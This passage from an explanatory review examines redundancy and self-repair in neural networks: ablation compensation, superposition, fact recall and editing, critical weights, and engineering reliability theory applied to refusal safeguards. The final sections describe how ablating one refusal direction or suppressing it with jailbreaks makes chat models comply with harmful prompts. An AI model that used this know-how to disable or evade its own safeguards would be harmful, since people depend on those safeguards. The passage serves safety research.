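Here "own" is the direction's contribution when the core carries no signal, and the slope γ is the direction's sensitivity to the core. A direction with positive γ is a relay, whose contribution falls as the core's signal weakens, while one with negative γ is a counterweight, whose contribution rises.

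Of the 81 directions that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays, a ratio that depends on which directions the researchers chose to test. A reliable slope shows that a direction responds to the core, but the response may not follow a straight line closely.

In a separate test of the response's shape, the researchers fitted each line at doses of 1, 0 and −1 and used it to predict the contributions at 0.5 and −0.5. The predictions explained between 65% and 91% of the variation, depending on the model, but connecting the measurements on either side of each new dose gave better predictions. The results support a smooth and roughly linear response but do not prove that it is exactly linear. Beyond λ = −1, most responses level off and the law no longer holds.

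### Was the compensation there all along?

The dose account and the dormant-backup account predict different curves. A dormant backup should do nothing while the signal weakens slightly, then respond sharply below some threshold, whereas a counterweight should respond even to a small change. The smooth curves favor the counterweight account for the directions in this experiment.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* concludes that compensation is already present in the intact model. This is true of the sensitivity, γ, but the extra support for the answer may still appear only after the ablation. Three directions in the Mistral model show the difference. These are their contributions according to the fitted lines, in logits:

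| Direction | Normal signal (λ = 1) | No signal (λ = 0) | Reversed signal (λ = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterweight that opposes the verdict | −0.79 | −0.39 | 0.01 |
| Counterweight that supports the verdict | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| Relay | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

When the signal disappears, the first direction's contribution rises by 0.40. This would count as compensation in an ablation study, although the direction still opposes the right verdict. The second direction also has a negative slope, but it supports the right verdict, and more strongly without the signal, so it acts as a partial backup. Calling both directions counterweights obscures the difference between erasure and true self-repair.

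A direction could follow the law even if it contributed nothing in the intact model. If own = 0.5 and γ = −0.5, its contribution is 0 at the normal dose and 0.5 when the signal is gone. The law therefore allows a backup that is inactive in normal use, as long as it doesn't switch on suddenly at a threshold.

The researchers also applied the law to GPT-2 small, with two of the name movers as the core. Seven of the ten later heads they tested followed it, all with negative slopes. The head known for copy suppression had by far the largest slope, which fits the idea of a standing opponent. Five of the seven were backup name movers. In the measurements by Gong and colleagues described earlier, the eight backups together supported the right name before the ablation and supported it more afterwards. As a group they resemble the second row of the table, so the dose law describes these backups in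 a new way but doesn't show that they are merely opponents whose opposition weakens.

Larger models also show both kinds of response. In GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* reports 0.97 logits of repair after the ablation of ten heads. Weaker copy suppression provided 0.32 logits of this, and the combined response of all other components provided 0.51, which may include further opponents as well as backups.

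The dose account also allows for true dormant backups, components that have almost no sensitivity in the intact model and become active only after an ablation. The paper's appendix calls this "genuine gating" and states that the results don't rule it out.

### The disagreement over normalization

Rushing and Nanda estimated that normalization offsets around 30% of an ablated head's direct effect. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* reports that normalization explains at most 4.5% of the compensation the researchers checked. These figures are shares of different quantities and come from different interventions, so they need not conflict.

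Removing a head's output usually shortens the final vector, so normalization scales up what remains and offsets part of the deletion. The dose experiments instead replace a neuron's value with one that points toward the opposite verdict, which need not shorten the vector and can lengthen it when the dose is large. In half of the cases checked, the change in normalization worked against the compensation. Rescaling also can't explain why the directions in this check switched from opposition to support, because it multiplies every contribution by a positive number.

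The researchers say that their check doesn't apply to ordinary deletions, so the 4.5% figure isn't a reason to ignore normalization when ablating a whole head. The GPT-2 XL results, which did involve deletion, fall between the two. After ten heads were ablated, normalization accounted for the remaining 0.14 of the 0.97 logits of repair, about 14%.

### Predicting compensation and changing it

If compensation comes from a fixed sensitivity, developers may be able to predict some of it before they ablate anything. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* compares the direction the core neuron writes to the residual stream with the directions each later component responds to. The closer the match, the larger the slope γ tended to be. The rank correlation between the two ranged from 0.55 to 0.82 across the four models, where 1 would mean an identical ranking.

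For refusal, a developer who had found a core component could use the same comparison to shortlist later components to test. The comparison predicts the size of γ but not its sign, so the developer couldn't use it to tell a counterweight from a relay. It also misses influence that travels through attention patterns. It matches a component's effect in the intact model about as well as it matches γ, so it may indicate general importance as much as a capacity to compensate.

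Iterative inference suggests that a later component able to make up for a missing step may also perform that step in the undamaged model on other texts, as the backup name movers do. Developers could therefore also search for components that help refuse some dangerous requests but have little effect on others, where an earlier component has already done the work. Neither method would reliably find a backup that becomes active only after severe damage.

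The dose paper conjectures that its argument also applies to refusal and unlearning, but reports no experiments on either. If refusal partly recovers after someone ablates a refusal direction, the recovery could come from components that stop suppressing refusal. This would give limited protection, because a component that has stopped suppressing refusal can't add any further recovery.

Compensation develops during pretraining, before models are trained to refuse. In all four model families, the dose researchers found the same responses in versions that had only been pretrained. In OLMo 7B, an open research model, Patrawala and colleagues saw no consistent correction between neighboring layers 5% of the way through pretraining, but it had begun to appear by 21% and then grew stronger. Refusal training therefore starts with a network that already compensates, and changing only that training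 may leave much of the compensation in place.

Later training can still make a model more tolerant of corrupted input. When Garg and Beck fine-tuned their ten-layer model on sequences with half of the positions corrupted, the level of corruption at which it still reached 50% accuracy rose from 40% to 90%. Accuracy on intact sequences barely changed, from 99.9% to 99.7%, but fine-tuning on sequences with 90% corruption cut it to 60%. In Llama-3-8B, similar fine-tuning generally helped, but the gains depended on the task and the type of corruption. A model trained to cope with corrupted text may still fail when it loses an attention head.

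## Are facts and skills stored in one place or in many?

A network can make up for a lost component only if some other part holds the same information or can compute it again. The evidence on how often this happens is mixed. A model can usually recall a fact through more than one series of layers, but some abilities depend on a handful of connections, and setting a few weights to zero can ruin an entire model.

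### Overlapping directions

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as whether a text is in French. In a linear representation, each feature has its own direction in activation space, and a layer's output is the sum

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …,

where wᵢ is the direction of feature i and fᵢ is the strength with which that feature is present. A layer with n neurons has room for only n directions at right angles to one another. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent more features than this by letting the directions overlap. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) classes superposition as one kind of distributed representation.

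In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that a network can store more features than it has dimensions. They trained a tiny network to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were usually present together, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network stored all five, with their directions arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

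The drawback is that the features interfere with one another. If only the first feature is present, with a strength of 1, reading along each of the five directions gives 1 for that feature, 0.31 for each of its two neighbors and −0.81 for each of the two on the far side, although those four are absent. The network then applies a ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero, which removes the two values of −0.81. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading before the ReLU removes the other two as well, but lowers the correct reading to 0.69. When several features are present at once, their interference adds up, so the scheme works only if most features are absent most of the time.

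The pentagon also shows what happens when someone deletes a neuron. Let neuron A be the horizontal axis and neuron B the vertical one, and tilt the pentagon so that no corner lies on either. The table gives the share of each feature's signal that remains, read along its own direction:

| Feature (angle) | Neuron A deleted | Neuron B deleted | Direction of feature 1 subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (9°) | 2% | 98% | 0% |
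| 2 (81°) | 98% | 2% | 90% |
| 3 (153°) | 21% | 79% | 35% |
| 4 (225°) | 50% | 50% | 35% |
| 5 (297°) | 79% | 21% | 90% |

Deleting either of the two neurons weakens all five features but removes none completely. The losses are large because each neuron is half of the layer. In a layer of 1,000 neurons, deleting one removes, on average, a thousandth of a feature's signal. Subtracting a feature's direction removes that feature, but it also removes part of every feature that overlaps with it.

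Superposition is therefore not the same as having a spare copy, because each feature still has only one direction to lose.

It is uncertain how much real language models use superposition. Many of their neurons respond to several unrelated things, as superposition predicts. But Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, point out that two features at right angles also make a neuron respond to both if their directions lie between the neuron axes. They count features as superposed only if their directions overlap and a decoder can still recover each one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still calls superposition in large language models a hypothesis.

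### Spare neurons and spare parameters

Vedant Nanda, Till Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, measured how evenly information is spread across a layer's neurons. They picked a random 20% of the 2,048 neurons in the layer before the output of ResNet50, an image-recognition network. They then trained a simple classifier on those neurons alone to sort the small pictures in the CIFAR10 dataset into ten classes. Its accuracy was within 5% of that of a classifier trained on the whole layer. Different random picks did about equally well, so no particular subset held the information.

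How many neurons the layer could lose depended on the task. It could lose 90% of them and keep 90% of its full accuracy on CIFAR10, but only 20% to keep the same share of accuracy when telling apart 102 kinds of flower. Networks retrained with a narrower layer had much less redundancy.

The researchers trained a new classifier for each subset of neurons, so it could adapt to the neurons that remained. The later layers of a working network can't adapt this way. The experiment therefore shows that the information survives the loss of most neurons, but not that the network would still work.

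Some spare capacity doesn't belong to any particular neuron. Matveev, Esser and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, trained small "student" networks to imitate a "teacher" network and asked how many directions in the space of parameters matter for a student's behavior. If the parameters change by a small amount δ, the behavior changes by about

½ δᵀHδ,

where H is a matrix that records how sensitive the outputs are to each combination of parameters. The eigenvectors of H with the largest eigenvalues are the directions that matter most. The researchers kept only the part of the trained parameters that lies along the top k directions, and looked for the smallest k that restored the student's performance.

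When the student was narrower than the teacher, each added neuron (21 parameters) raised k by 10.8. Once the student was as wide as the teacher, each further neuron raised k by only 1.7, so most of the added capacity was spare. Yet three standard pruning methods kept more parameters as the student grew. Pruning removes individual weights or neurons, but the directions that don't matter combine parameters from all over the network.

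Matveev and colleagues call this spare capacity "degeneracy", using the word in a mathematical sense that differs from the biological one. Their evidence comes only from small networks. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, k kept growing roughly in proportion to the network's size, though it remained a small fraction of the number of parameters. If large models behave like the students, an engineer who deletes neurons one at a time will underestimate how much of the network is spare.

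### Several routes to one fact

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, traced which layers of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B must process a subject's name for the model to recall a fact about that subject. One of their prompts is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which the model completes with "German". Each layer adds information to the vectors at the position of Merkel's name, and the model uses those vectors at the end of the prompt to produce the answer.

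They first found where the processing is complete. To freeze the name's vectors after a given layer, they copied them into every later layer. Working up from the bottom of the network, they found that layer 9 was the first at which the model still answered "German" after the freeze.

Next they looked for layers that the name could skip on the way to layer 9. They ran the model on a second prompt, "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is", whose answer is "English". They then fed the unprocessed vectors for Merkel's name straight into a higher layer, and filled the layers in between with the vectors for Gates. The model still answered "German" when they jumped as far as layer 4, but it answered "English" when they jumped to layer 5, so the longer jump had skipped something necessary.

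The researchers kept layer 4 as the first step, then jumped again from its output, this time to layer 8. The search repeats this until it reaches layer 9 or until freezing the latest output is enough to produce the right answer. The result is a short list of layers, called a path, all of which are necessary.

To look for an alternative, they repeated the search without the limit at layer 9, so that a path could end deeper in the network. They applied the whole procedure to 2,000 facts in each model, with these results:

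| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Facts with an alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Average length of first path | 5.9 | 8.0 |
| Average length of alternative path | 9.5 | 10.5 |
| Average final layer of first path | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| Average final layer of alternative path | 13.9 | 18.1 |

The path lengths count the unprocessed vectors as a step. For about a third of the facts in each model, the researchers could also join the start of the first path to the end of the alternative path and still get the right answer.

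The true number of paths is probably higher, because the search always takes the longest jump it can and skips most other combinations. But an alternative path may not be an independent backup, because it only has to differ from the first path somewhere. The two can share a layer, and damage to that layer could disable both. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that a circuit search in Pythia models returned different structures that were functionally interchangeable. The number of circuits found may therefore exceed the number of separate mechanisms.

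Hochman and colleagues also don't know whether the models use the deeper paths in normal operation, because they inserted Merkel's unprocessed name directly into a deep layer. The depth of the alternative paths also depended on the method. When the skipped layers held Merkel's own earlier vectors instead of those for Gates, the average final layer in Llama rose from 13.9 to 17.7. The experiment shows that later layers can do the work of earlier ones, but not whether they would do so if someone deleted the earlier ones.

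### Finding a fact and changing it

If many layers can supply a fact, the place where researchers find it may not be the best place to change it. The usual way to find a fact is causal tracing. In one example, a model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 as the next word after "The Space Needle is in the city of". Researchers add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", and the probability falls to 0.001. They then restore the original values a few neighboring layers at a time and conclude that the layers which bring "Seattle" back carry the fact.

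In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether locating a fact in a model shows where to edit it. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, recalled correctly, and tried to make it give false answers instead. They used ROME, a method that changes one matrix in one MLP layer. At every layer they tried except the last, ROME achieved on average more than 96% of the largest possible increase in the false answer's probability.

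The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in ROME's success. Adding the tracing result for each fact raised this to 94.8%, so tracing was almost no help in predicting whether an edit would succeed. The researchers then tried other kinds of edit, including erasing a fact by making the true answer less likely. Across all the kinds of edit and four editing methods, tracing explained at most 3.2% of the variation beyond what the choice of layer explained.

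They suggest an explanation: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." An edit at one layer can then override what the model has gathered at others. Hochman and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on their paths. Recall takes several steps, so an edit can work by changing any step the model can't skip, whether or not that step stores the knowledge.

Causal tracing may also be less precise than it looks. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that tracing placed the Eiffel Tower's location at layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on the prompt's wording. The mismatch between where tracing finds facts and where edits work best also varies by model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) covers two models that fill in blanked-out words instead of writing from left to right. In LLaDA, the layers where tracing found facts were also the best ones to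 edit, with a correlation of 0.98 across layers. In Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits worked over a much wider range of layers. These correlations compare layers, whereas Hase and colleagues compared individual facts.

A model can also spread knowledge out without duplicating it. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) traced which layers a model relies on when it gives a rule as a formula, describes it in words or applies it to an example. In GPT-J, formulas and descriptions depended most on layers 2 to 4, and examples on layers 13 to 15. Editing only the early layers may change how the model states a rule without changing how it applies the rule.

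### What an edit leaves behind

A change to one layer can override a fact even though the model can reach that fact in several ways. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, argue that the edit outweighs the other routes and leaves the original fact in place. They studied ROME and the related method MEMIT, which spreads its change over several layers.

Suppose an edit makes a model complete "Marie Curie discovered" with "krypton" instead of "radium". The researchers looked for weights in the edited layer that they could set to zero to bring "radium" back. They trained a single list of such weights, called a mask, on 3,000 edits at once, so that they couldn't tailor it to any one fact. Then they applied it to edits they hadn't used in training.

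In GPT-2 XL, the mask zeroed 10% of the weights in the layer that ROME had edited. The model then preferred the original answer for 82% of the new edits, up from almost none before the mask. Across three models and both methods, the figure ranged from 68% to 82%. Preferring "radium" to "krypton" is a weaker result than answering "radium", but the top prediction also matched the unedited model's in 60% to 78% of cases. The mask's training never included these facts, so they must still have been in the network.

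The researchers then compared what each layer contributed to the answer. In GPT-2 XL, the layer edited by ROME wrote a signal about 35 times as strong as normal. Attention heads in later layers concentrated on this signal, while later MLP layers worked much as before the edit. The mask eliminated the excess attention.

In a further test, ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38% when the masked weights were kept switched off during editing. Most edits therefore depended on these weights, though more than a third succeeded without them.

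An edited model can therefore still contain the old answer after passing the usual test, which is only whether it gives the new answer. Unlearning would have the same weakness if it only suppressed information in a model without removing it.

### Functions with few alternatives

Other functions are much more concentrated. *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, described earlier, traced more than half of a true-or-false verdict to one or two neurons. In Llama-3-8B it was a single neuron in layer 18. The model's margins for the right verdict on a true statement and on the matching false one added up to 7.78 on average. When the researchers gave the neuron the value it has on the opposite statement, the total fell to 3.67.

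Because this swap inserts evidence for the wrong verdict, silencing the neuron would probably do less damage. The remaining 3.67 still favors the right verdict, so the rest of the network carries out much of the function. But a 53% loss from one neuron is far more than we would expect if the function were thoroughly distributed.

Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, looked directly for a backup and didn't find a strong one. They studied how models choose between nouns for living and lifeless things. For example, "The bridge was inspected by the" should be followed by a word like "engineer", and "The bridge was flooded by the" by a word like "storm". They tested GPT-2 small and three models with 3 or 4 billion parameters, and scored each sentence by m, the average logit of several hundred nouns for people minus that of several hundred nouns for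 things.

To find out which connections between components matter, they ran the model on the "flooded" sentence but gave selected connections the values they have on the "inspected" sentence. They measured the result as

faithfulness = (m with the swap − m for "flooded") / (m for "inspected" − m for "flooded").

A value of 1 means the selected connections transfer the whole preference for a person, and 0 means they transfer none of it.

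When the researchers removed the 20 most important connections from each of the four full models, faithfulness fell below 0.1 every time. Removing other groups of 20 did no comparable damage. The researchers then searched the rest of the network for a replacement circuit, first after deleting these 20 connections and again after deleting the whole circuit they had found. Neither search found a strong backup.

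Yet the function is spread over many connections. To reach a faithfulness of 85%, the researchers needed 1.74% of all connections in Qwen and between 7% and 13% in the other models, a larger share than for the task with Mary and John. The many parts that contribute to the choice seem to depend on a few early ones. The first MLP layer, which processes the verb before later layers use it, was among the most important components in every model. It was also the hardest MLP layer to do without in Wang and colleagues' experiments.

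The failure to find a backup is only limited evidence that none exists. The researchers used only sentence pairs on which the model had chosen correctly, slightly less than half of them. Their search ranks connections by an approximate score, so it could miss a backup made of many weak connections. The circuit also covers only part of what the models know about living things, and other parts of the network must handle the rest. When the researchers changed both the sentences and the possible answers, the full models still chose correctly 84% to 94% of the time, but the circuits alone did so only 5% to 52% of the time.

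### Weights that a whole model depends on

Removing a few critical parts of a language model destroys nearly all its abilities. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) tested "super weights", individual parameters that earlier researchers had found by tracing unusually large activations to their source. They measured the damage as perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. Zeroing the super weights in OLMo-7B raised its perplexity from 9.59 to 42,024. In the smaller OLMo-1B, perplexity rose 3,663-fold, and three other models also collapsed.

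In five other models, the researchers chose weights only for their size, and zeroing them had no measurable effect. Size alone therefore doesn't identify a super weight. The test doesn't show whether these five models have no super weights or have them elsewhere.

Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, found the same fragility in neurons. In each of 21 models, the largest with 72 billion parameters, they ranked the neurons by how strongly each reacted to noise in the input, then switched them off in that order until the model failed. Several models failed after three neurons were switched off, while one with 32 billion parameters failed only at the 28th.

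The failure can be sudden. When a 70-billion-parameter model was asked for the capital of France, the probability of "Paris" was 0.74 with one critical neuron turned off, 0.46 with two off, and 0.000005 with three off. At that point, more than 30,000 other tokens ranked higher. Testing only the first two neurons would have suggested that the model coped fairly well.

Losing these neurons ruins predictions of every kind, so they must supply something that most of the network relies on, rather than store a particular fact such as the name of the French capital. Deleting them is useless for capability removal because it destroys the whole model. They aren't an obvious weak point for refusal either, because a collapsed model can't give a useful answer to a dangerous request.

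### Which functions tend to be redundant

Whether a function is redundant seems to depend less on whether it is a fact or a skill than on where its steps come in the computation. Several layers can add what the model knows about Angela Merkel to her name, and several heads can copy a name to the output. Steps like these tend to have alternatives, unlike steps such as the first processing of a verb, which feeds everything after it, or the work of the critical neurons and super weights, which affect the whole model. This fits Rushing and Nanda's impression that models don't repair some basic types of attention head.

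The verdict neurons are a partial exception, since they sit in the middle and later layers but still account for half of the result. A single function can also combine both kinds of step. For example, recall of a fact may have several routes through the layers that process the name, but all of them may need the same early step to read the name.

The pattern is too rough to replace testing, and standard scores don't predict redundancy well. *Effective Does Not Mean Useful* (2026) measured how far other pathways could take over a component's effect and compared the results with these scores. A common estimate of a component's importance had a rank correlation of only 0.24 with the measured result. Scores of how similar two components are had a correlation close to zero, so we can't assume that similar components back each other up.

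This pattern is discouraging for safety because ordinary training may make hazardous knowledge, which developers want to delete, more redundant than refusal, which they want to keep. Models learn hazardous knowledge in pretraining, as they learn facts such as Merkel's mother tongue, so they can probably recall it by several routes. Refusal in ordinary chat models, however, can collapse when a single direction is removed. Hazardous knowledge may not behave like other facts, since the recall experiments used one-word answers and a long laboratory procedure may include steps with no alternative route.

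## When does a second mechanism protect a behavior?

A second refusal mechanism adds little protection if whatever disables the first also disables the second. Engineers have studied this problem since the 1950s, and simple probability shows how much it matters, both for behavior developers want to keep and for capabilities they want to delete.

### The same calculation for keeping and deleting

Suppose a model has k mechanisms that can each produce a refusal alone, and each fails with probability p. If they fail independently, the probability that all of them fail is pᵏ. For three mechanisms with p = 0.1, that is 0.1³ = 0.001, a hundred times lower than for one mechanism.

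Now suppose that a fraction β of each mechanism's failures comes from a shared cause that disables all of them at once. This cause occurs with probability βp. When it doesn't occur, each mechanism can still fail separately, with probability

r = (1 − β)p / (1 − βp),

which keeps its overall failure rate at p. The probability that all k fail is then

βp + (1 − βp)rᵏ.

With β = 0.2, the risk is about 0.0205, roughly twenty times the risk with independent failures. The shared cause accounts for 0.02 of it, and adding more mechanisms can't reduce that part.

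The same calculation applies to capability removal, where the developer wants every copy to fail. If each deletion succeeds with probability 0.9, independently of the others, the developer has a 73% chance of removing all the copies when there are three and a 35% chance when there are ten. To have a 99% chance of removing all ten, the developer would need each deletion to succeed with probability 0.999.

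The table gives the probability that every mechanism fails, or that every copy goes:

| | Independent | 20% from a shared cause | All from a shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 safeguards, each failing with probability 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.0205 | 0.1 |
| 10 safeguards, each failing with probability 0.1 | 0.0000000001 | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| 3 copies, each deleted with probability 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.9 |
| 10 copies, each deleted with probability 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.9 |

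A shared dependency therefore weakens a safeguard and makes a capability easier to delete, but the two effects differ in size. A modest shared cause multiplies the risk to three safeguards by twenty, but it hardly helps a developer who is deleting three copies. To gain much, the developer would have to disable a step that all the copies need. That step might also serve harmless knowledge, as an early step that reads people's names would.

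### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the theory of redundancy for computers whose parts sometimes make errors. His *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, based on lectures from 1952 and printed in 1956, proposed running three copies of a machine and taking a majority vote. If each copy is wrong with probability η, independently of the others, at least two are wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³, which is 0.028 for η = 0.1. This is higher than the 0.001 above because a correct majority needs two working copies, whereas refusal in the first example needed only one.

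The part that counts the votes can also fail. If it errs with probability ε, the error rate of the whole becomes

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

If the component that takes the majority vote errs with probability ε, the result is wrong with probability ε even when all three copies are perfect. A system is never more reliable than a single part that every answer must pass through. Von Neumann also showed that repeated voting fails completely if ε is 1/6 or more, because the probability of a correct output approaches 1/2.

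Von Neumann's better design replaced every wire with a bundle of wires. A bundle means "yes" if at least 93% of its wires are active and "no" if at most 7% are. With parts that err 0.5% of the time, a bundle of 1,000 wires malfunctions in about 3% of operations, and a bundle of 5,000 in about 6 per million. The design needs errors to fall at random across the bundle, so he added a stage that shuffles the wires. He also said it was unrealistic to assume that a part always errs with the same probability, regardless of its inputs and history.

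A distributed representation resembles such a bundle, but subtracting one direction affects all of its neurons at once, and von Neumann's calculation excludes events of that kind.

Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The International Atomic Energy Agency defines it as multiple component failures from shared root causes. Analysts have recognized such failures as significant contributors to risk since the early days of probabilistic risk assessment for nuclear power plants, according to *Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors* (Ma, Atwood and Schroeder, 2021). US regulators keep a database of these failures, which Ma, Atwood and Schroeder use to estimate how often several components fail together.

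### Twenty-seven programs with the same mistakes

Copies of a hardware part often fail separately because they wear out at different times. Software doesn't wear out, and copies of one program all contain the same mistakes. Some engineers therefore proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs to the same specification and the system takes a majority vote. The method assumes that people who work independently make different mistakes.

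In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at universities in Virginia and in Irvine, California, wrote 27 programs that decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a program they had already checked extensively.

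Of the 27 programs, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests, and six of those never failed. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same test about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, about ten times as many, and on two of these tests eight programs failed.

The overlap was much greater for some pairs. Out of a million tests, one program from Virginia failed on 2,297 and one from Irvine on 936. If their failures had been independent, the two would have failed together about twice, but they did so 325 times. Another Irvine program failed on only 97 tests, but the Virginia program also failed on 94 of those. As a backup, this Irvine program would have been needed on the 2,297 tests that the Virginia program failed. It failed on 4% of them, compared with 0.01% of all tests.

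About half of the faults the researchers found involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers. Others forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places.

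The experiment covered one problem and fairly short programs, written mostly by people with little professional experience. It doesn't show that a second version is useless, and the researchers explicitly rejected that reading. Supporters of N-version programming still attacked the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it. The method has recently attracted new interest because, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes, language models have made extra versions of a program cheap to produce.

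Multiplying the versions' measured failure rates doesn't solve the problem, because it assumes the versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify that assumption at the very low failure rates life-critical systems require.

Refusal mechanisms in a language model are more like these programs than like hardware that wears out. The same training run usually produces all the mechanisms from the same examples, so a kind of request missing from those examples may get past every one.

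### Many refusal features, one point of failure

Coalson and Hong gave four ordinary chat models 200 harmful prompts, first with the models intact and then with one refusal direction ablated. The table shows how many of the prompts drew harmful answers:

| Model | Intact | One direction ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 1.0% | 66.5% |
| Llama3-8B | 2.5% | 92.0% |
| Gemma2-2B | 2.0% | 91.0% |
| Gemma2-9B | 1.5% | 60.0% |

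Coalson and Hong conclude that any redundancy among the several features involved in refusal is "not functional". They call such a system "fail-open" because the model complies when part of it breaks. A fail-closed system defaults to the safe action instead, like a Swedish railway system mentioned by Knight and Leveson, which ran two programs and turned the signals red whenever they disagreed.

Jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past refusal, seem to exploit the same weak point. Coalson and Hong tested six kinds that look very different, including persuasive rewordings and scrambled text. All six reduced activity along the refusal direction, by up to 83%.

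A further experiment tested whether this weakening causes the failure. The researchers used a version of Gemma2-9B with additional refusal training. One of the jailbreaks still succeeded on 82% of prompts and reduced activity along the refusal direction by 96.4%. When the researchers restored that activity as the model wrote its answer, the jailbreak's success rate fell to 0%. Adding a random vector of the same size instead left the rate at 80%. For this model and attack, the loss of one direction explains nearly the whole failure.

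### Why counting features doesn't count safeguards

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*) studied eleven categories of refusal in three chat models, including refusals of dangerous requests and of questions that were incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. They found a direction in activation space for each category. In Gemma-2-9B, most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.4 to 0.6, and some were nearly at right angles.

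Strengthening any of the eleven directions had almost the same effect, making the model refuse more harmful requests and more harmless ones. The choice of direction mainly changed how the model refused, for example by citing a policy or by asking for missing information. Finding eleven directions therefore does not show that the model had eleven separate safeguards.

Joad and colleagues propose that many kinds of refusal share a core of features, while specialized features shape the style. When they ablated the direction for safety refusals, refusal of dangerous requests collapsed. The models still declined about 30% to 50% of requests in the categories unrelated to safety, so those refusals depend partly on something other than that direction. However, ablating a direction computed from a mixture of all eleven categories suppressed refusal broadly.

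Separate features can also be too weak to serve as backups. *Minionese* (2026) studied refusal across many languages and found several directions whose strengths varied across languages almost independently of one another. But the average gap between harmful and harmless requests shrank quickly after the first direction. In one model, Aya, harmful requests in Japanese and Korean scored lower on the second direction than harmless ones, so if the first direction failed on a harmful Japanese request, the second would make refusal even less likely.

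Some features affect only the wording, some depend on the same core, and some work only in certain languages, so counting features is a poor way to estimate how many failures a model can survive.

### What makes a backup useful

A second mechanism protects a behavior if it can produce the behavior alone, fails for different reasons than the first, and survives later training.

How often refusal fails depends heavily on how many of its mechanisms must work. With three mechanisms that each fail independently 10% of the time, refusal fails 0.1% of the time if any one is enough, 2.8% if two are needed, and 27% if all three are needed. The last rate is worse than the 10% from relying on a single mechanism. All three can be needed when their signals must add up to a threshold. For example, if refusal needs a total signal of 2.0 and each mechanism supplies 0.9, three mechanisms exceed the threshold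 but two fall short.

The better test of whether a feature is sufficient for refusal in normal use is to disable all the other known mechanisms and see whether the model still refuses. Strengthening the feature until the model refuses doesn't show this, because the feature's natural signal may be much weaker. In the comparison model that Coalson and Hong trained by blocking only the newest direction, adding any one of five of the ten directions made the model refuse more than 20% of harmless requests. If each of the five had also been sufficient at its natural strength, harmful answers should have stayed rare until nearly all ten directions were gone. Instead, harmful answers increased steadily as the researchers removed the directions one by one.

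Letting any one mechanism trigger a refusal also means that more harmless requests are refused. If three mechanisms each wrongly block 2% of harmless requests, independently of one another, together they block 5.9%.

Mechanisms can fail separately only if they depend on different things. Two mechanisms that rely on the same early signal will both fail when a jailbreak hides it. If one reacts to the request and the other reacts to the answer as the model writes it, they have different inputs, though they might still share a later step. Knight and Leveson recommend against leaving such differences to chance. They point out that hardware designers look for common failure modes and change their designs to eliminate them.

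Later training could break both mechanisms at once, since one round of fine-tuning can change every mechanism in a model. A dormant backup may be especially vulnerable, because ordinary training does little to preserve it. If each round of fine-tuning had a 10% chance of breaking the backup, it would have only a 59% chance of surviving five rounds. Developers would therefore need to disable the primary mechanism and test the backup again after every significant update.

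### When someone chooses the fault

All the probabilities so far describe faults that occur by chance. If each input x arrives with probability P(x), the risk is the sum of P(x) over the inputs on which every mechanism fails. An attacker doesn't draw inputs from this distribution, so if the attacker can find an input that defeats every mechanism, its rarity in ordinary use offers no protection. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, eight programs failed together on only two tests in a million, but an attacker who knew one of those inputs could use it every time.

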